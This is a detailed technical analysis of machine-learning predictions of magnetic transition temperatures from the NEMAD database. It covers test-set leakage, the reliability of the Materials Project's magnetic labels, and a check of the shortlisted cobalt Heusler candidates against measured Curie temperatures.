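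An MAE of 56 K is still much lower than the error from always guessing the average Curie temperature, which Mahata and Priefer found to be 231 K on their smaller selection from NEMAD. No model that uses only formulas could reduce the error to zero, because measurements of the same composition typically differ by about 42 K.

### High temperatures and large misses

On the full 2024 dataset, all three models underestimated Curie temperatures above 500 K, the range the search focused on. Itani and colleagues took this as a sign that the database needed more high-temperature compounds.

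Belot and colleagues traced the cause by predicting the Curie temperature for every possible mixture of two elements, in steps of 1%, and comparing the results with measurements. Between measured compositions, the predictions drifted towards 293 K, the average of the training data, instead of following a smooth curve. For alloys with high Curie temperatures, this produced deep valleys that should not have been there. A random forest can drift this way because it averages over training compounds with the same answers to its questions, and when a compound's Curie temperature is unusually high, most of those compounds have lower ones.

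Even with a much larger training set, a model still tended to predict high Curie temperatures too low. Jung, Jung and Cole (2024), in *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials*, collated about 35,000 Curie temperatures and tested their model on compositions it had not trained on. They list 90 examples, chosen at random from those with predicted values of around 600 K or more. In 64 of them, the prediction was below the average measured value. Most of the misses were modest, with an average gap of 6.7%.

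The evidence is mixed on whether a compound with a high predicted Curie temperature probably has an even higher real one. The examples of Jung and colleagues suggest that it does, but the results of Belot and colleagues do not. In Belot and colleagues' tests, the errors depended on the measured temperature but not on the predicted one, so they couldn't fix the bias by shifting and scaling the predictions. Someone who screens unmeasured compounds has only the predicted values, so they can't tell which of them are too low.

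In every row of the table, the RMSE is far above the MAE. The two would be equal if all the errors were the same size. If eight predictions out of ten were off by 20 K and the other two by 230 K, the MAE would be 62 K and the RMSE 104 K, almost exactly XGBoost's scores on the thinned data. The real errors vary more, but the pattern is similar: 63% of XGBoost's test predictions were within 50 K of the measurement, and some of the rest must have been off by hundreds of degrees. Mahata and Priefer had to allow 277 K on either side of their final model's predictions to build intervals that contained the measured value about 90% of the time.

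### Different materials with the same formula

A model whose only input is a chemical formula has to make the same prediction for every material with that formula. For example, the formula Fe covers two forms of iron with different magnetic behaviour. Ordinary iron, whose atoms sit at the corners and centre of a cube, is ferromagnetic. Another form, with atoms at the corners and on the faces of the cube, survives at low temperature in tiny particles inside copper, where it is antiferromagnetic.

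Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For each formula, they used the median of the published Curie temperatures, regardless of the samples' crystal forms. For the neodymium-iron compound NdFe₂, they had measurements of 328 K, 453 K and 578 K. Their model predicted about 568 K, which is roughly 115 K above the median but only 10 K below the highest measurement. Without more information about the three samples, we can't tell how good that prediction is.

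The same atoms can be arranged differently even on the same crystal lattice. In an ordered alloy each element occupies its own sites, while in a disordered one the elements share sites at random. The arrangement affects which atoms are neighbours, and so the exchange interaction between them. For alloys of iron, platinum and palladium, *Machine Learning Approach to Predict the Curie Temperature* (2025) therefore uses both composition and the degree of atomic order as inputs. NEMAD has no field for atomic order.

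### Similar compounds in the training and test sets

Itani and colleagues divided their compounds into training and test sets at random. This is a fair test only if the test compounds differ from the training compounds about as much as the compounds the model will later be used on. *Model Validation via (LOCO) CV* (2026), by Citrine Informatics, a company that sells AI software for developing materials, explains that this condition often isn't met because scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials. A random split can therefore make a model look more accurate than it would be in a real search.

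NEMAD probably has this problem, though the 2024 version doesn't report a test for it. The team merged repeated compositions before training, so the same composition can't be in both sets. But each member of a series has its own entry, so La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ and La₀.₆₅Sr₀.₃₅MnO₃ count as two compounds, although they differ in only one atom in a hundred. If a test compound comes from a series of five, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of being in the training set, the chance that at least one of them is there is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. A model can then do well just by giving the test compound nearly the same temperature as its neighbour.

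Abedi Orang, Alaei and Oganov (2025), in *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning*, tried to remove near-duplicates. They added up the differences between the element fractions of two formulas and kept only the simpler formula if the total was below 0.01. The two lanthanum compounds above differ by 0.02, so both would have stayed in. Removing every neighbour would discard much of the data. Keeping related compounds on the same side of the split wastes less data. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) does this by grouping materials by the host compound they are variations of.

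Mahata and Priefer measured a simpler version of the effect in their selection from NEMAD, which still contained repeated compositions. With a random split, 150 of the 343 test records had a composition that was also in the training set, and the MAE was 93 K. When they put all records of a composition in either the training set or the test set, the MAE rose to 114 K and R² fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The size of the gap is uncertain because the first result came from a single split, while the second is an average over twenty splits in which R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.74.

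Their stricter split still allows similar compositions in both the training and test sets. Mahata and Priefer cite a 2018 study of superconductors by Meredig and colleagues, in which R² fell from 0.87 to 0.30 when whole chemical families were held out. The drop could be different for Curie temperatures, but the result shows how much of a good score can depend on test compounds resembling the training data.

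Burganova and colleagues used Néel temperatures from NEMAD to compare their model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar compounds. The MAE was 43 K overall, but 68.5 K for the 4.3% of test compounds that were chemically furthest from anything in the training data. R² for those compounds was only 0.12, barely better than guessing the average.

Another check is to test a model on a collection that someone else compiled. Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025), in *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, trained several models on the 2024 release of NEMAD. The best was Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that picks the cut-off points in its questions at random. It had an MAE of 51 K on NEMAD compounds but about 91 K on an outside dataset. Belot and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 69 K to 90 K, when they tested on a second collection. The 90 K figure may be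 too low, because 1,189 of the 3,194 compounds in that collection were also in the first.

Part of the rise in error comes from the datasets listing different measured values for the same compounds, rather than from unfamiliar chemistry. Still, for a compound from outside NEMAD, an error of around 90 K seems more realistic than the 56 K in the abstract of the 2025 version.

The error also depends on the type of compound. Ajaib and colleagues sorted the NEMAD compounds into four groups by composition and trained a separate model on each. R² was 0.80 for a group rich in iron, cobalt and rare earths, and 0.73 for one with many alloys of manganese and nickel. It fell to 0.58 for oxides and to 0.38 for a small carbon-rich group, where the MAE was 139 K. In oxides, magnetic atoms often interact through the oxygen atoms between them, and the strength of this interaction depends on angles and distances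 that don't appear in a formula. The carbon-rich group had only 760 compounds, so its model had little training data.

### More data, cleaner data and crystal structures

Belot and colleagues estimated that they would need nearly three times as much data to reduce their error from about 70 K to 50 K. Their two collections together had 4,562 different compounds. The 2024 version of NEMAD had 2.6 times as many ferromagnets, but its random forest had an MAE of 70 K, about the same as theirs. More data alone did not bring the expected improvement, possibly because the compounds in NEMAD are more varied and so harder to predict.

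The results of Abedi Orang and colleagues suggest that data quality matters more. They first used Court and Cole's 2018 database, which shrank to about 3,700 entries after cleaning. Their best single model, CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, reached an R² of only 0.66. When they looked into why, they found wrong temperatures and materials, such as copper, that aren't ferromagnetic. They then checked 2,504 compounds by hand against several sources, and the same method reached an R² of 0.87.

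Some of that gain must come from the test set, because even a perfect model scores lower when the test values contain errors. But hand-checking also gives a model better training data, and a dataset about a fifth the size of NEMAD's was enough to match the R² in the 2025 abstract. NEMAD has far fewer extraction errors than the 2018 database, so it would probably gain less from hand-checking.

Abedi Orang and colleagues raised R² further, to 0.91, by combining a graph neural network with CatBoost. The graph links the elements in a formula rather than the atoms in a crystal. The network learns how pairs of elements affect each other and condenses each formula into 32 numbers, which CatBoost takes as input. The network alone reached an R² of only 0.78.

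Jung and colleagues report the lowest errors of the formula-only models, with an R² of 0.92 and an MAE of 41 K. However, they define R² slightly differently, as the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, which a constant bias doesn't affect. A model whose predictions were all 100 K too low would score a perfect 1. The MAE does reflect such a bias, but it comes from random splits of their own collection, with the same risk of similar compounds appearing in both the training and test sets.

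The benefit of including crystal structure is harder to judge. In the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues gave XGBoost the crystal system (one of seven broad shapes of the repeating unit) and the space group as extra inputs. The MAE was 52 K, 10 K lower than their best formula-only result, but only 5,176 entries had this information, so the test sets were again different. Burganova and colleagues added symmetry and other structural features to their Néel model and found no measurable improvement.

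Unlike the other two teams, Schoener and colleagues used the positions of the atoms, which they got by matching NEMAD entries to measured crystal structures. They trained a graph neural network in which each point is an atom and each link gives the distance to a neighbouring atom. The mean absolute error for Curie temperatures was 44.7 K when they matched entries by composition alone and 37.3 K when the space group also had to match. For Néel temperatures, the errors were 28.9 K and 22.6 K.

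Schoener and colleagues compare these figures with the 56 K and 38 K of the 2025 version and attribute the difference to the crystal structures. That is plausible, since exchange depends on the distances between atoms. But their matched datasets are smaller and contain only compounds with a known structure, which may be easier to predict. Where several structures matched the same entry, a random split could also have put some in the training set and others in the test set, so the network would already have trained on the temperature it was supposed to predict. They don't describe a safeguard against this. The cleanest comparison would be to train a formula-only model on the same matched compounds.

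The Curie temperature can also be calculated from physics. *Predicting the Curie temperature of magnetic materials with automated calculations* (Brännvall, Persson and colleagues, 2024) uses density functional theory to compute the energy needed to turn a crystal's ordered atomic moments in random directions. The more energy this takes, the higher the Curie temperature should be. The paper then corrects for the number of magnetic neighbours and the entropy of the disordered state. Its best model had an MAE of about 126 K on 32 known magnets, even with two constants fitted to measured values. That is more than twice the error of the NEMAD models on their own test compounds. But the energies are calculated from the crystal itself rather than inferred from similar compounds in a training set, so this method should be less likely to fail on unfamiliar chemistry.

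## How the shortlist was drawn from the Materials Project

To find new magnets, Itani and colleagues applied these models to compounds from the Materials Project. For the 2024 version, they downloaded the formula, type of magnetic order and stability of each compound that the project labels as magnetic, then removed compounds already in NEMAD. They ran their classifier on the rest and kept only those for which its label matched the Materials Project's. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.

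The temperature models then narrowed these compounds to the final lists. A ferromagnet qualified if XGBoost and the neural networks both predicted a Curie temperature above 500 K. An antiferromagnet needed only XGBoost to predict a Néel temperature above 100 K. Sixty-two ferromagnets (10% of those that reached this step) and 19 antiferromagnets (8%) qualified.

Itani and colleagues say on their poster that they used stable compounds. A compound is stable here if no mixture of other known phases with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. Stability makes it more likely that a chemist could make the compound, but it doesn't show how to make it.

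The 2024 version doesn't say how many compounds the team started with. Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted 58,996 magnetic entries in the Materials Project in *Crystal symmetry predicts unconventional magnetism*. Many of those aren't stable, but 839 compounds is still a small remainder. The classifier may have rejected some real magnets. Its training data allowed it to learn partly to tell NEMAD's formulas from the Materials Project's, and if it did, it would tend to label any Materials Project compound non-magnetic. Such mistakes would remove good candidates from the search without adding false ones.

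### How the Materials Project labels a ferromagnet

For most compounds, the Materials Project's label comes from a single DFT calculation that starts from a ferromagnetic arrangement. The DFT program adjusts the electron density until the energy settles, and a second program then assigns the label based on the final magnetic moments, as *Learning Magnetic Order Classification from Large-Scale Materials Databases* explains.

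The second program is part of pymatgen, an open-source library for analysing materials. Pymatgen's documentation describes the resulting label as "not guaranteed to be correct, just a best guess". As one safeguard, the Materials Project script that calls the program, which Debian copies as *magnetism.py*, discards moments below 0.2 Bohr magnetons (the standard unit for atomic moments) on elements that aren't normally magnetic. For comparison, an iron atom in ordinary iron has a moment of about 2.2 Bohr magnetons.

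In *Magnetic Ordering Search*, a thread on the Materials Project's help forum, Shortall_Brian asked how to search for ferromagnetic materials. A member of the project's team, mkhorton, gave the search term but warned that the label is not a prediction, a caution also found in the project's documentation. When asked later about studies that had trained classifiers on these labels, mkhorton thought the studies would be wrong unless they used only the roughly 5,000 compounds that the project had searched systematically.

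Another user, error_323, asked about iron monoxide, a well-known antiferromagnet, in *FeO is FAM*. By then the project had labelled several forms antiferromagnetic, but the cubic form was still labelled ferromagnetic, and the person who replied couldn't say why without investigating.

*Learning Magnetic Order Classification* estimates how common such errors are. In a simple ferromagnet, the magnetic pattern repeats at the same intervals as the crystal, so a compound whose pattern repeats over a longer distance can't be one. The paper uses two classifiers trained on measured magnetic structures to recognize such compounds. Both classifiers flagged 7,843 of the compounds that the Materials Project labels ferromagnetic. Of these, 1,003 contain no magnetic ions, and their labels come from small magnetic moments left over when a calculation stops slightly short of the exact answer.

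The study then searched the literature for 100 of the 7,843, chosen at random:

| Evidence found | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Measurements show it is not ferromagnetic | 4 |
| Related compounds suggest it is not ferromagnetic | 22 |
| It contains no magnetic ions | 16 |
| It could be ferromagnetic | 5 |
| No magnetic measurements found | 53 |

From this, *Learning Magnetic Order Classification from Large-Scale Materials Databases* puts the share of false alarms at 5% or less. That estimate is too low because it counts all 53 compounds without measurements as correctly flagged. Of the 31 compounds that contain magnetic ions and have some evidence either way, five (16%) could be ferromagnetic. Even at that rate, thousands of the Materials Project's ferromagnetic labels are wrong.

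The labels are probably more reliable for the shortlisted compounds. Most of the examples the study confirmed as mislabelled are oxides, sulfides and halides, while 20 of the 22 ferromagnets in the 2024 version's main text contain no oxygen and look metallic. *Predicting metallicity and magnetic ground states with machine learning and high-throughput DFT*, a conference abstract, reports that DFT often describes the magnetism of metals well without empirical corrections. But labels for metals can also be unreliable. The 100 compounds in the literature check include the alloy HfCrAu₂, for which the study found no magnetic measurements.

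Trying more arrangements would improve the labels but not make them certain. In *Magnetic Structures Database from Symmetry-aided High-Throughput Calculations* (2026), DFT identified the experimentally determined arrangement for 340 compounds, 83% of those tested. The Materials Project also treats every moment as pointing either up or down, so it can't represent spiral arrangements.

### How much a matching label adds

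Requiring two labels to match helps remove obvious mistakes. For example, a classifier trained on real magnets should rarely classify a compound with no magnetic ions as magnetic. But a match on "ferromagnetic" is weak evidence against antiferromagnetism, because the Materials Project applies that label so broadly. Among its compounds with at least one potentially magnetic element, about 51% are labelled ferromagnetic and only 5% antiferromagnetic.

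Suppose the Materials Project labels 95% of real ferromagnets and 70% of real antiferromagnets as ferromagnetic (both figures are invented). If, based on the classifier alone, a compound has a 90% chance of being a ferromagnet rather than an antiferromagnet, the odds are 9 to 1. A ferromagnetic label from the project multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which raises the probability only to 92%.

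An antiferromagnetic label is more informative, because a compound usually gets one only if the calculation moved away from its ferromagnetic starting point or the project found a better arrangement in a systematic search. If the invented figures stay the same and all the remaining compounds have antiferromagnetic labels, a match multiplies the odds by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6. The magnetic order of the 237 antiferromagnets is therefore probably more trustworthy, even though the classifier is less accurate for antiferromagnets.

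The two sets of labels also differ because the Materials Project has a separate label for ferrimagnets and the NEMAD classifier does not. The team didn't explain in the 2024 version how they handled ferrimagnets. If they kept only compounds whose two labels matched, they would have dropped every compound labelled ferrimagnetic, including any with a high Curie temperature.

### Absence from NEMAD

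Removing the compounds already in NEMAD was the only step that checked whether a candidate was new. A compound could pass because nobody had measured its Curie temperature, or because the measurement was in an article the team hadn't collected or GPT-4o had missed it. The 2024 database accepted only compositions with a transition temperature, so a compound would also have counted as new if researchers had made it but measured only its room-temperature magnetization.

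The comparison could miss a compound that is already in NEMAD if the two databases write its formula differently. The 2024 list includes MnCo₂Si, which experimenters usually write as Co₂MnSi. Comparing the formulas as text would not match them, but comparing the fractions of each element would. The team doesn't say which method they used. When Schoener and colleagues matched NEMAD to a collection of crystal structures, they first converted the formulas to a standard reduced form. That conversion doesn't fix formulas with comments attached, which Burganova and colleagues had to clean up, or account for samples whose measured composition differs slightly from the ideal. An entry for Co₂.₀₂Mn₀.₉₈Si wouldn't exactly match Co₂MnSi, although for most purposes it is the same material.

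The filter can also remove crystal forms that nobody has studied. If it compares only formulas, a measurement of one form of a compound eliminates all the others.

### A predicted Curie temperature of 520 K

A compound with a predicted Curie temperature of 520 K is over the threshold by 20 K, much less than the average error of 56 K reported for the 2025 version. To estimate the chance that its real Curie temperature is also above 500 K, we need to know how the errors are distributed. Itani and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the size of their errors. If errors are equally likely in either direction and s is their average size, that curve gives

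chance of being below 500 K = ½ × exp(−(predicted temperature − 500 K) / s)

For 520 K and s = 56 K, the chance is ½ × exp(−20/56), or 35%, so the compound has a 65% chance of really being above the threshold. An average error of 90 K, as in tests on collections other than NEMAD, lowers that to 60%. The margin matters much more for compounds near the threshold than for those far above it:

| Predicted Curie temperature | Chance of exceeding 500 K, average error 56 K | Chance of exceeding 500 K, average error 90 K |
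|---|---|---|
| 520 K | 65% | 60% |
| 600 K | 92% | 84% |
| 700 K | 99% | 95% |

The percentages for 600 K and 700 K are somewhat too high, because the models make very large errors more often than an exponential curve predicts. The percentages also apply only if the compound is a ferromagnet. In testing, about 90% of the compounds that the classifier labeled as ferromagnets were labeled correctly, so the 65% becomes 0.90 × 0.65, or about 58%, ignoring the small contribution of the Materials Project's label.

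In the 2024 version, both XGBoost and the neural networks predict temperatures above 600 K for all 22 ferromagnets in the main text. Any borderline cases must be among the other 40, which are in the supplement. Predictions for a single compound can still differ widely, as with MnCo₂Si, for which the three models gave 662 K, 823 K and 991 K.

Requiring both models to predict a temperature above 500 K removes some false candidates, but fewer than two independent tests would. XGBoost and the neural networks were trained on the same measurements and used the same inputs, so both can make similar errors on an unusual compound. The antiferromagnets didn't have to pass this two-model check. The neural networks predicted Néel temperatures below 100 K for four of the nine in the main text. For TaFeO₄, XGBoost predicted 122 K and the networks 53 K. XGBoost was slightly more accurate in testing, with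 an average error of 32 K against 36 K for the networks.

### Why a shortlist can favour overestimates

The calculation for 520 K treats the compound as a random pick. But the team picked compounds for their high predictions, and a prediction can be high because it is an overestimate.

Suppose that every prediction is wrong by 56 K, half of them too high and half too low. A compound predicted at 520 K then has a real Curie temperature of either 464 K or 576 K. If the collection contains 60 compounds at 464 K and 40 at 576 K, the model will predict 520 K for 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. Of those 50 compounds, 60% will really be below 500 K, because the collection has more compounds at 464 K than at 576 K.

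Training can correct for this. A decision tree averages the Curie temperatures of similar training compounds, so its prediction is low if most of those temperatures are low. But the correction is right only if the new compounds have the same mix of high and low Curie temperatures as the training data. The Materials Project compounds seem to have lower Curie temperatures. Only 10% of the 602 ferromagnets had predictions above 500 K, while 22% of the ferromagnets in NEMAD have measured Curie temperatures above 600 K.

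The team's thinned dataset, which lacks about 60% of the compounds with Curie temperatures below 300 K, could add to the problem. A tree might, for example, group ten training compounds together, five at 250 K and five at 650 K. Their average is 450 K, so a new compound in the group would miss the shortlist. After thinning, about two of the 250 K compounds would remain, the average would rise to 536 K, and the same new compound would qualify. The 2024 version doesn't specify which dataset was used to train the screening models, but the best-scoring versions of XGBoost and the neural networks were both trained on the thinned one.

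However, the models trained on the full dataset tended to underestimate high Curie temperatures, so the shortlist's predictions may not be too high overall. Overestimates are most likely to matter just above 500 K, where a small error is enough to put a compound on the list.

### From 62 candidates to 25

The 2025 version uses the same thresholds but lists 25 ferromagnetic candidates, 60% fewer than the earlier version, and 13 antiferromagnetic candidates, 32% fewer. The abstract doesn't explain the drop.

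The most obvious explanation for the drop from 62 candidates in the 2024 version to 25 is that NEMAD grew. The larger database would have contained more of the Materials Project's compounds, and the team would have removed these before making predictions. If this accounts for most of the drop, many of the 62 candidates were already in the experimental literature when the team listed them.

Retraining the models on more data would also have changed the predictions. A compound predicted at 520 K by both models drops off the list if either estimate falls by just over 20 K. Retraining can add compounds too, so the 25 need not all come from the original 62.

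The team may also have tightened the rules, for example by requiring the random forest to predict more than 500 K. That change alone would not have removed any of the 22 ferromagnets in the 2024 version's main text, since the random forest's lowest prediction for them was 516 K. Finally, the Materials Project updates its data. If it compared more magnetic arrangements for a compound and replaced a ferromagnetic label with an antiferromagnetic one, the compound would no longer match the classifier's label. New calculations can also change which compounds count as stable.

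Comparing the two full lists with the enlarged database would show how many candidates disappeared because NEMAD now included them. If most disappeared for that reason, adding more papers would probably remove some of the remaining 25.

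## Which compounds the models picked and whether they were new

The abstract of the 2025 version doesn't list its 25 ferromagnetic candidates, but the main text of the 2024 version lists 22 of its 62. These 22 show what kind of compound the models tend to pick, though any of them may have been dropped from the later list.

Several of the 22 are familiar materials whose Curie temperatures physicists had measured before the preprint appeared. Those measurements allow an informal test of the models and help readers judge whether "previously unknown" fairly describes what the models found.

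### The 22 ferromagnetic candidates

The printed formulas list elements in order of increasing electronegativity, which makes some well-known compounds hard to recognize. The table adds the form experimenters are more likely to use, or a simpler formula for the same composition.

| Group | Printed formula | Usual or simpler form | Neural networks (K) | XGBoost (K) | Random forest (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
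| Cobalt-based Heusler | MnCo₂Si | Co₂MnSi | 823 | 991 | 662 |
| | MnCo₂Ge | Co₂MnGe | 767 | 900 | 803 |
| | MnCo₂Sn | Co₂MnSn | 802 | 798 | 767 |
| | MnCo₂Sb | Co₂MnSb | 617 | 691 | 672 |
| | MnAlCo₂ | Co₂MnAl | 805 | 757 | 700 |
| | MnGaCo₂ | Co₂MnGa | 740 | 668 | 648 |
| | AlFeCo₂ | Co₂FeAl | 912 | 928 | 907 |
| | FeCo₂Ge | Co₂FeGe | 1,051 | 1,068 | 999 |
| | NbAlCo₂ | Co₂NbAl | 770 | 609 | 605 |
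| | TaAlCo₂ | Co₂TaAl | 729 | 609 | 516 |
| Cobalt-based Heusler, mixed | GaFe₂Co₄Si | Co₂FeGa₀.₅Si₀.₅ | 1,042 | 1,013 | 1,007 |
| | Ga₃Fe₄Co₈Si | Co₂FeGa₀.₇₅Si₀.₂₅ | 1,151 | 1,157 | 1,010 |
| | Mn₂GaCo₄Ge | Co₂MnGa₀.₅Ge₀.₅ | 804 | 722 | 658 |
| | Fe₃Co₃Si₂ | Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si | 1,042 | 939 | 913 |
| | VFeCoGe | CoFeVGe | 609 | 710 | 729 |
| Rhodium compound | LiFeRh₂ | Rh₂FeLi | 636 | 690 | 577 |
| Nitrides | Fe₃RhN | | 677 | 689 | 625 |
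| | Fe₃PdN | | 646 | 673 | 622 |
| Carbide | AlFe₃C | Fe₃AlC | 697 | 784 | 669 |
| Phosphide | Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ | | 734 | 655 | 643 |
| Oxides | Ba(FeO₂)₂ | BaFe₂O₄ | 660 | 659 | 658 |
| | Sr₆(CoO₃)₅ | Sr₆Co₅O₁₅ | 642 | 746 | 620 |

Fifteen of the 22 are cobalt-based Heusler compounds. Heusler compounds are a large family of metallic crystals, typically with the formula X₂YZ, in which each element ideally occupies its own set of sites. Ten of the fifteen have exactly that formula, with cobalt as X. Three others have two elements sharing the Z sites, VFeCoGe has four elements in equal parts, and Fe₃Co₃Si₂ is Co₂FeSi with a quarter of the cobalt replaced by iron.

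The family is named after Friedrich Heusler, who in 1903 made a ferromagnet out of copper, manganese and aluminium, none of which is ferromagnetic alone. It now has more than 1,500 members, according to *B2 disorder-driven magnetic properties of hydrothermally synthesized Fe–Co–Al full Heusler alloys*. Physicists have studied the cobalt-based ones intensively for spintronics, which uses the spin of electrons as well as their charge to handle information. Theory predicts that in a perfect crystal of Co₂MnSi, all the electrons that carry current have the same spin.

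Heusler compounds have their own specialist database, JuHemd. *Interpretable machine learning of magnetic transition temperature in Heusler magnets* (2025) reports that it has 653 experimental entries for 186 ferromagnetic or ferrimagnetic Heusler compounds, or about three and a half per compound. A family studied this closely is very unlikely to contain magnets that nobody has noticed.

It isn't surprising that the models picked compounds rich in iron and cobalt. In the 2024 version, the strongest predictors of a high Curie temperature include the proportion of iron, the proportion of cobalt, and the combined share of iron, cobalt and nickel. Iron and cobalt make up three quarters of the atoms in five of the 22 compounds, and every model predicted Curie temperatures above 900 K for those five. Mahata and Priefer, who also trained their models on NEMAD data, arrived at alloys rich in iron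 and cobalt too, although they had weighted their search towards such alloys.

None of the 22 contains a rare-earth element, but 16 contain cobalt and three contain a precious metal (rhodium or palladium). The other three are the barium-iron oxide, the aluminium-iron carbide and the lithium-iron phosphide. The two oxides are probably the least reliable entries on the list, because models that use only the chemical formula are less accurate for oxides and the Materials Project often mislabels oxides as ferromagnetic.

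Eight of the nine antiferromagnetic candidates in the main text contain oxygen, often alongside bromine, fluorine or selenium, and two contain a rare earth, either lanthanum or lutetium. XGBoost's predicted Néel temperatures range from 102 K for Ba₂Mn₂Se₂OF₂ to 300 K for Sr₂FeBrO₃, for which the neural networks predicted only 139 K. Another candidate, TiFeO₃, has the same formula as ilmenite, a common mineral and major titanium ore.

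### Measured Curie temperatures

At least seven of the 22 ferromagnets have published measurements. The review *Heusler alloys for spintronic devices* lists Curie temperatures for bulk samples of four of them: 985 K for Co₂MnSi, 905 K for Co₂MnGe, 694 K for Co₂MnGa and 693 K for Co₂MnAl. *First-principles calculations and experimental studies on Co2FeGe Heusler alloy nanoparticles* (Ahmad, Srivastava and Das, 2021) reports 1,060 K for Co₂FeGe.

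*Magnetic properties and Curie temperatures of disordered Heusler compounds* (Fischer, Karel and colleagues, 2016) reports on a series of alloys made by gradually replacing iron with cobalt. The highest Curie temperature in the series was 1,069 K, for Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si, which has the same composition as Fe₃Co₃Si₂ on the list. The seventh measurement is 393 K for Co₂NbAl, from *Large Improvement of Thermoelectric Performance by Magnetism in Co‐Based Full‐Heusler Alloys*.

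The next table subtracts these measurements from the predictions, so a minus sign means that the model's prediction was too low.

| Compound | Measured (K) | Neural networks | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂MnSi | 985 | −162 | +6 | −323 |
| Co₂MnGe | 905 | −138 | −5 | −102 |
| Co₂MnGa | 694 | +46 | −26 | −46 |
| Co₂MnAl | 693 | +112 | +64 | +7 |
| Co₂FeGe | 1,060 | −9 | +8 | −61 |
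| Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si | 1,069 | −27 | −130 | −156 |
| Co₂NbAl | 393 | +377 | +216 | +212 |
| Average size of the error | | 124 | 65 | 130 |

XGBoost's average error of 65 K is almost the same as its error on NEMAD's own test compounds. The other two models' errors were about twice as large as on those test compounds. The random forest underestimated five of the six highest transition temperatures, which fits its known tendency to pull extreme values towards the average.

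Six of the seven compounds stay ferromagnetic above 500 K, which matters more for the shortlist than their exact Curie temperatures. That is a respectable result, but the seven are not a random sample of the 62. They all belong to one family, and researchers have studied some of them closely partly because they were known to have high Curie temperatures. We therefore can't judge from this comparison how well the models do on the nitrides, the carbide, the phosphide or the oxides.

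The measured values are also uncertain. Ahmed, Boyer and Niewczas (2018), in *Magnetic and structural properties of Co2MnSi based Heusler compound*, measured the Curie temperature of Co₂MnSi in two ways. They heated a single crystal grown from the melt and recorded its length. Its rate of expansion peaked sharply at 1,017 K, where the magnetic order disappeared. Electrical resistance measurements gave about 1,014 K, roughly 30 K above the figure in the table.

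The bulk figures for Co₂MnSi seem the better comparison, because the Materials Project describes bulk crystals and two independent bulk measurements nearly agree. The review also lists 690 K and 900 K, without marking those samples as bulk. Against 690 K, the random forest's prediction of 662 K would be close, while XGBoost's 991 K would be about 300 K too high.

Even a good single crystal has some atoms on the wrong sites. Ahmed and colleagues studied a powdered sample using neutrons, which distinguish cobalt from manganese much better than X-rays do. They found manganese on about 6.5% of the cobalt sites and cobalt on about 7.6% of the manganese sites. The Co₂FeGe sample was further from the ideal structure, with particles about 23 nanometres across in which the elements shared sites at random. An ordered bulk crystal might have a different Curie temperature, though *Investigation on structural,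 electronic and magnetic properties of Co2FeGe Heusler alloy* (2020) also describes the alloy's Curie temperature as very high.

### Were these compounds in the training data?

The team removed compounds already in NEMAD before making predictions, so the models should never have trained on these seven. This is uncertain, though, because it would be odd if tens of thousands of articles on magnetism had yielded no Curie temperature for Co₂MnSi.

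One possible explanation is that the team compared formulas as text. All ten simple cobalt Heusler compounds on the list have their elements in an order experimenters rarely use, so a text comparison could have missed any of them. The models could then have learned these compounds' Curie temperatures during training.

XGBoost's errors are consistent with this. Its errors for Co₂MnGe, Co₂MnSi and Co₂FeGe are 5, 6 and 8 K, much less than the 42 K by which repeated measurements of one composition typically differ in NEMAD. Its errors for the more obscure Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si and Co₂NbAl are 130 K and 216 K. The random forest's error of 323 K on Co₂MnSi is evidence against it, because a random forest usually fits its training compounds fairly closely. But each model trained on only part of the data, and Co₂MnSi could have been in XGBoost's part and not in the random forest's.

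With only seven compounds, the pattern could easily be luck. Anyone with the 2024 release of NEMAD could check whether it contains these compounds by looking up their formulas in the usual form. If it contains several, the comparison above is weak evidence of how well the models predict unfamiliar compounds, and the two large XGBoost misses are more informative than the hits.

### The niobium compound

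All three models predicted a Curie temperature above 600 K for Co₂NbAl, more than 200 K above the measured 393 K, even though the XGBoost and random forest predictions were within 4 K of each other. The close agreement between the three predictions for BaFe₂O₄ (658, 659 and 660 K) is therefore only weak evidence that they are accurate.

An overestimate this large should be uncommon. If XGBoost's errors follow the exponential curve used to calculate the chances for a compound predicted at 520 K, it would overestimate by 216 K or more for about one compound in 65 if its average error were 62 K, and about one in 22 if it were 90 K. One such miss among seven compounds is weak evidence for the larger average error.

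The models' inputs help explain the mistake. Co₂NbAl is Co₂MnAl with niobium in place of manganese. Cobalt still makes up half the atoms, so the combined share of iron, cobalt and nickel is still 0.5, and the average periodic table column falls only from 9.5 to 9. The separate fractions for manganese and niobium do change, but a model can learn what that change means only if its training data include enough similar niobium compounds.

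The swap removes the most strongly magnetic atoms. In Co₂MnSi at room temperature, Ahmed and colleagues found a moment of about 2.4 Bohr magnetons on the manganese sites and only about 1.0 on the cobalt sites. Niobium has no magnetism of its own, so the magnetic order depends almost entirely on the cobalt atoms and can be very weak. *Shape memory ferromagnets* reports that in the related compound Co₂NbSn, the cobalt atoms have moments of only about 0.36 Bohr magnetons and the order disappears at 119 K.

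Physicists had a simple way to anticipate the low value. For many cobalt-based Heusler compounds, the total magnetic moment m of one formula unit, in Bohr magnetons, follows from counting the outer electrons N of its atoms:

m = N − 24

This is a form of the Slater–Pauling rule. Each cobalt atom contributes nine electrons, manganese seven and aluminium three, so Co₂MnAl has 28 and should have a moment of 4. The measured value is 4.01. *Geometric, electronic, and magnetic structure of Co2FeSi* reports that the Curie temperatures of these compounds rise roughly linearly with their moments.

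That paper used the trend to question an older measurement of Co₂FeSi, which had given a moment of 5.18 and a Curie temperature above 980 K. The electron count gives a moment of 6, for which the trend implies a Curie temperature above 1,000 K. In the results of Fischer and colleagues, the Curie temperature is 1,045 K.

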